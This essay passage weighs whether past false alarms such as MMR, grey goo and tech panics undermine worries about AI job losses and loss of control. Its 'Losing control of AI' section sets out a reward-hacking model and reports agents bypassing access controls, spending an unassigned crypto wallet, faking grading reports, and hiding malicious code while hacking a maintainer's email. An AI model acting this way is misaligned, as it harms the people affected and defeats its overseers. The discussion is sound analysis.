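The factor in this formula is how many times more often a sign appears in true warnings than in false ones. Mazur's finding that research-based warnings were true more than twice as often as others is a different ratio, but an invented example shows how the two are related. Suppose 16 of his 31 warnings came from ordinary research, and 13 of these were true, compared with 5 of the other 15. Research-based warnings would then be true 2.4 times as often as the others. 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%) would be research-based, which gives a factor of about 3.1.

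With so few cases, a factor like this could easily change. If new evidence overturned two of the 13 verdicts, the factor would drop to about 2. Anyone who searches 31 cases for patterns is also likely to find some that are due to chance, so the signs need testing on a fresh set of warnings. It would be a mistake to multiply the factors for several signs without checking that the signs are independent. If scientists' warnings also tended to appear when no other scares were in the news, multiplying would count some of the same evidence twice.

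A sign can also mislead, as it did for the MMR vaccine. The 1998 study came from researchers at a London hospital and appeared in a leading journal, so a parent using the invented factor of three would have put the chance of a real danger at 81%. Reading the study should have lowered that figure considerably, because it described only 12 children and had no comparison group. Most British children had the vaccine at around the age when parents first notice autism, so some cases would have followed soon after vaccination even if the vaccine was harmless.

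The large studies that followed were far more informative than any early sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a study has a 95% chance of finding no link if the vaccine is harmless, but only a 5% chance if it causes autism as often as people feared. Each study that finds no link divides the odds of danger by 19. One such study lowers the parent's estimate from 81% to about 18%, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 1%.

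The choice of reference class also matters less as direct evidence accumulates. With the same factor of three, a parent who started from 4 false alarms in 32 warnings would have put the probability of danger at 95%, and one who started from 47 in 75 would have put it at 64%. After three such studies, both parents would put it well below 1%.

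## Whether past false alarms count against worries about AI

Large studies could directly test whether the MMR vaccine was dangerous. Nobody can yet run a comparable study on whether people will lose control of artificial intelligence, or on how many jobs it will eventually eliminate, so many people argue from history instead. They point out that people once feared novels, comics and the collapse of society in the year 2000, and that little of the harm they feared occurred. They conclude that the same will probably be true of AI.

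### The record and the bias

The strongest argument that past false alarms count against worries about AI starts from the fact that no technology has destroyed civilisation, although people have expected several to do so. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) traces alarm about tools for thinking back to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and calls this base rate informative. But it adds that the record does not settle the case of AI, because earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, whereas AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can do the reasoning for them.

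How reassuring the record is depends on how many cases it contains. Suppose that n technologies each had the same chance r of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Physicists and biologists have seriously considered perhaps five such dangers: a burning atmosphere, escaped genes, strangelets, black holes and runaway nanotechnology. Even if each had a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. With 100 cases, the chance per case that gives the same result falls to about 3%. But nobody could find 100 cases without including many that are much less like AI. Even 100 survivals would be biased evidence because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about the Earth's own survival, people can only observe a history in which they survived.

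Sceptics also argue that people are biased towards alarm, because frightening stories attract readers and campaigners need donors. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of AI safety panic a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. One trigger in September 2026 was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Repeated alarms are a good reason to stop treating each new one as news. But they are not yet a record of failed predictions, because nobody can tell in 2026 whether a warning about the end of the decade is right.

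### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), turned the argument into a general pattern. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, they describe four stages:

1. Trusting Beginnings: few people know the new tool, and fear is low until alarmists start to describe imaginary harms.
2. Rising Panic: politicians repeat the fears, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most outrageous claim.
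3. Deflating Fears: the public starts using the tool and finds that it is useful.
4. Moving On: the alarmists turn to something newer.

Grady and Castro's examples are printed books, recorded sound and films. In 1884 the *Boston Globe* reported that two 14-year-old boys had run away from home after reading cheap novels. A 1926 headline blamed jazz for a murder. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, blamed films for youth crime in 1916, but in 1932 he told Parliament there would probably be more crime without the cinema. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text and images, in the second stage. They advised lawmakers to put off any new law aimed at it until the last stage.

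But leaded petrol went through the same stages, from a quiet launch to the panic of 1924 and then decades of calm, while it went on poisoning children. A lawmaker who waited for the last stage would have seen no reason to act, because the public was calm. As with Orben's cycle, the fact that a fear faded is poor evidence that it was wrong.

One of the cycle's examples is also doubtful. Grady and Castro call musicians' fears for their jobs unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But films with recorded sound did replace cinema orchestras, and thousands of musicians lost their work around 1930. Live music earns far more in the United States today than in the 1970s, but that did not help the cinema musicians, just as the later growth of cotton factories did not help most handloom weavers.

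Grady and Castro accept that many past concerns were legitimate, and that some harms never arrived because society and markets adapted. But society sometimes adapted by passing a law, as with steam boilers. If lawmakers had to wait for a fear to fade, they could not use legislation to ease it, as they sometimes have in the past.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument from history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because people first have to turn new methods into products and then learn to use them, and organisations have to change around them. Each stage can only go so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs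 of not replacing it are well known.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match those of its makers. A bank does not need to trust a cashier's character if the cashier cannot open the safe. In their view, even an AI that improved its own design would face external limits, such as laws, access to equipment and the time experiments take.

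This argument is stronger than the tech panic cycle because it offers a mechanism for safety, which evidence could contradict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to automate AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, suggests that their thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it wrong.

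The prospect of self-improvement has since become more important to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will regularly test for it. They note that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

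This is useful evidence that AI could not do open-ended research by itself at the time of the test. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because people have recently tended to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have been quite accurate if read as six to 18 months.

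But Todd scored forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and predicting its effects on society is a separate skill. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that most of his predictions about society were wrong even about the direction of change, and he conceded this. They add that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by 2025, and that few foresaw that flattering chatbots might feed some users' delusions.

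### What one failed warning can prove

The popular version of the argument from history is much cruder than any of these. It gives one example of a groundless fear, such as the fear of comics, and concludes that AI is safe. People who worry about AI have an easy reply, which is that other fears came true. Their fuller reply goes roughly like this:

1. One failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everyone already knew. A doctor once mistook a harmless mole for cancer, but that doesn't make the next mole harmless.
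2. The example might carry a little weight if someone had drawn it at random from all past warnings. But a person who goes looking for a false alarm will find one, however rare false alarms are.
3. Perhaps the example is meant to remind listeners of a general bias towards panic. But it is just as easy to cite a bias towards ignoring danger, with tobacco and leaded petrol as examples. To know which bias to correct for, we would have to know which mistake is more common.
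4. Even if we knew that, we usually have much better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

The same reply applies to a story often told by people who worry about AI. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard later recalled reading the report in a newspaper and thinking of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others tell this story to warn against assuming that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, is impossible. But one mistaken denial proves as little as one mistaken alarm. Scientists also said that perpetual motion was impossible, and they were right. Like the comics story, the Rutherford story refutes only an extreme view, in this case complete certainty that something is impossible.

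The third step requires a count of past warnings. Some people who worry about AI have called for a dataset that records whether each warning could have survived scrutiny at the time, and whether the people building the technology were worried themselves. Mazur's 31 cases come close, since he recorded who raised each alarm, but they are all health warnings.

The answer to the second question might not be the one its proposers hope for. Physicists working on the atomic bomb worried about igniting the atmosphere, and biologists splicing genes worried about epidemics. Both had good reasons, and both fears proved to be false alarms. But Oliver Evans called his high-pressure boilers perfectly safe, and Ethyl's scientists defended leaded petrol. In these few cases, the builders were wrong both when they warned of danger and when they denied it. The warnings did have one advantage, because they led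 to calculations and experiments that could settle the matter.

### Grey goo

The false alarm most like the fear of AI is probably "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines about the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours:

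2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler warned that assemblers able to feed on living things might escape and destroy all life. Assemblers that kept copying themselves would outweigh the Earth within two days, unless they ran out of raw materials first.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* in 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a new way because their products might copy themselves, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. In the mid-2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a campaign group, expected assemblers within about ten years. It warned of an arms race and wanted a single international body to control the technology.

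The earlier warning closely resembles the one about AI. Both describe growth that feeds on itself, and both came partly from people who admired the technology. Some people gave both warnings. Grady and Castro cite Joy's article as an example of alarm that later faded, and note that *Wired* followed it eight years later with a calmer article.

The fear of grey goo faded mainly because nobody could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinning chemist, argued that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and would stick to them. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government that they had seen no evidence that such self-copying machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They thought it more urgent to study tiny manufactured particles that people might breathe in. That year Drexler and a colleague, Chris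 Phoenix, argued that a nanotechnology factory would not need assemblers that could survive on their own, so a grey goo accident was very unlikely. Drexler said he regretted the phrase "grey goo", though he still feared that someone might deliberately misuse the technology.

Grey goo is therefore a false alarm so far, and precautions do not explain why it never appeared. The case shows that intelligent, well-informed people can describe a catastrophe in convincing detail even when nobody can yet carry out its first step. We can see whether the fear of losing control of AI has the same weakness by comparing how much of each mechanism people have observed.

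| Step | Grey goo, 2004 | Loss of control of AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine exists | No | Partly: agents can do long tasks, but not everything people can |
| It acts against its makers' wishes | Never observed | Observed repeatedly |
| It gets round attempts to stop it | Never observed | Observed on a small scale |
| People cannot regain control | Never observed | Never observed |

The last step in the fear of losing control of AI is as hypothetical as grey goo was, but no one can dismiss that fear by pointing to the first row, as the Royal Society could with grey goo.

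### Losing control of AI

The feared mechanism starts with training, in which developers give an AI system tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scorer is often another AI program and can make mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), explains that when the scoring program misses a cheat, it "pays out anyway", which makes similar cheats more likely.

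A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task earns one point and succeeds 40% of the time. Cheating also earns one point if the scorer misses it, which happens with probability m, and nothing if the scorer notices. Training then favours cheating when

m > 0.4.

If the developers also take away a point whenever they catch a cheat, the average reward for cheating is m − (1 − m), where m is the chance that a cheat goes uncaught, and training favours cheating only when m is above 0.7. If the task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.1 without the penalty and 0.55 with it. Training on harder tasks therefore requires better scorers, while the answers also become harder for people to check.

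There is now evidence that AI agents misbehave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a page of incident reports after a July 2026 hack that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. In one, an agent seeking hospital data from a government website had its request blocked, so it got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the program scoring the work did not consistently flag the problem. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and made a payment from it to finish its task. In October, a model that OpenAI was using as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

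The nineteen incidents can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out. The total also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish. It released its first reports under a new disclosure framework only in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI took months to discover many of the incidents, so it may not have found them all.

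The outside evidence includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on an agent running Anthropic's model Claude. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a standard way of training AI on people's ratings, described the test in a lecture in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade the software's maintainer, and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

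These cases let researchers watch for a small version of the feared event, just as the mouse experiments did. Feeding altered bacteria to mice produced results that counted against the fear of escaped genes, but the AI agents have lied, broken into systems and evaded controls, which is good evidence that this part of the fear about AI is correct. Concern about losing control of AI is therefore well founded.

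It is much harder to get from these incidents to a takeover in three years. The table shows invented estimates by two people. Each percentage assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to resist people effectively | 50% | 90% |
| Training gives it aims that its makers did not intend | 30% | 80% |
| It evades the controls on it | 10% | 50% |
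| People cannot regain control | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.15% | 18% |

If the incidents persuaded the sceptic to raise the second figure from 30% to 90%, the total would triple to 0.45%. That would still be far below 18%, because the two people also disagree about whether controls would hold and whether people could recover from a failure. Christiano's evidence is strongest on whether AI systems acquire unintended aims and whether they try to evade controls. It cannot show how often evasion would succeed against prepared defenders.

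Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about the last two steps, and the incidents count both for and against it. OpenAI responded by strengthening its security, monitoring more of its training, and cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing. These are the kind of outside controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But at least some of the incidents happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. If an agent can get into a government website or spend someone's money during a test, some risks arise during development, before customers, regulators or courts can intervene.

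John Quiggin's advice for most Y2K faults, "fix on failure", would work for some of these incidents. A company can refund a stolen payment, and can retrain or withdraw the model that made it. But it can do neither until it knows about the failure, which is why the late discoveries matter, and by definition nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic precautions can do damage too, and that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. This is a good argument against the most drastic precautions, but a weak one against monitoring agents, publishing incidents or keeping unreleased models off the internet, which would be sensible for a normal technology as well.

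### Who gains from the alarm

Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) calls the alarm an inverted moral panic because the loudest warnings of an AI catastrophe come from the chief executives, scientists and investors of the companies building AI, rather than from outsiders. On this view, warning that a product could end civilisation raises its market value by implying that it is very powerful.

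This charge fits poorly with the tech panic cycle, in which old industries that feel threatened often lead the alarm. Both accounts could be partly right, because artists who fear for their income and executives who talk about extinction are worried about different things. But a sceptic who uses both accounts should say which alarm each is meant to explain.

Advertising plausibly explains some of what executives say. It does not explain the warnings of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who are both academics, or of Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic. At the November lectures, Hinton admitted he had assumed for years that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Some people who warn about AI do have other interests. Grady and Castro point out that a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had predicted superhuman AI by 2021, received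 nearly $15 million in grants between 2016 and 2020. They also note that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded a rival AI company within a month. But think tanks that oppose regulation also rely on donors.

These interests affect which evidence deserves the most trust, but they do not show that the warnings are wrong. The same was true of James Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam. A chief executive's statement that AI might be dangerous is weak evidence, because it could serve the company whether or not it is true. OpenAI's incident reports are stronger evidence because, although they make its models look capable, they also show that the company failed for months to notice what its agents were doing. A test by a government institute is stronger still, because the institute has no AI model to sell.

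### Losing jobs to AI

The mechanism behind the fear that AI will take people's jobs is familiar. AI can lower the price of a translator's work, as the power loom lowered the price of a weaver's. Whether wages fall across the economy depends on whether new work appears for displaced workers. Weavers and clerks could eventually move to work that the machines of their time could not do. The point about reasoning in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* matters here because, if AI can do most kinds of reasoning, there may be less such work to move to.

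Forecasts of job losses have a worse record than forecasts of what AI can do. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years or perhaps ten. Bolt (2026) writes in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, on the conservative website Townhall, that Hinton has admitted the mistake, and concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one profession, but Hinton's error is more relevant to AI than the fear of comics is, because it concerns the same technology. It shows that a system can become good at a central task in a job without replacing the people who do it. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

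Headlines can add to the confusion between tasks and jobs. Grady and Castro give the example of a 2023 report that AI would affect 80% of American workers' jobs. The research behind it had found that about 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected. If the figure were exactly 10% for each of them, and their tasks took equal time, AI would affect

0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

of all work. Even "affected" does not mean replaced, since AI might only make a task quicker.

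There is some early evidence of harm. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This is what one would expect if AI did the simpler work that companies used to give to beginners. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen, so AI may not explain the whole decline. The economists tried to allow for such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, which makes their result more convincing than a simple count of layoffs.

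A count of layoffs would be hard to interpret because employers have reasons to blame AI. A manager cutting staff after a bad year may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernising. Companies that sell AI also benefit if customers believe it can replace employees. The workers who warn of this want to protect their pay, but so did the handloom weavers, who were right about what the machines would do to their trade.

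Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers that jobs would change radically, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This seems right about the speed, because a hospital or a court needs time to reorganise even when the software is ready. It is less reassuring for people in trades where no reorganisation is needed. A publisher, for example, can stop hiring illustrators as soon as it likes an AI system's pictures. If jobs disappeared quickly and new ones appeared slowly, there could be another long gap like Engels' pause, which the economy would eventually get through but which could last for most of a person's working life.

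Governments can prepare for job losses without first agreeing on how likely they are. For example, a government could promise to make up part of the lost pay of workers in any occupation where employment falls by more than a fifth in three years. The promise would cost almost nothing if the warnings proved false, and the money would reach workers in time to help if they proved true. This approach cannot work for a permanent loss of control of AI, because a payment afterwards would be useless. Any precautions have to come first, and someone has to pay for them even if the danger never appears.
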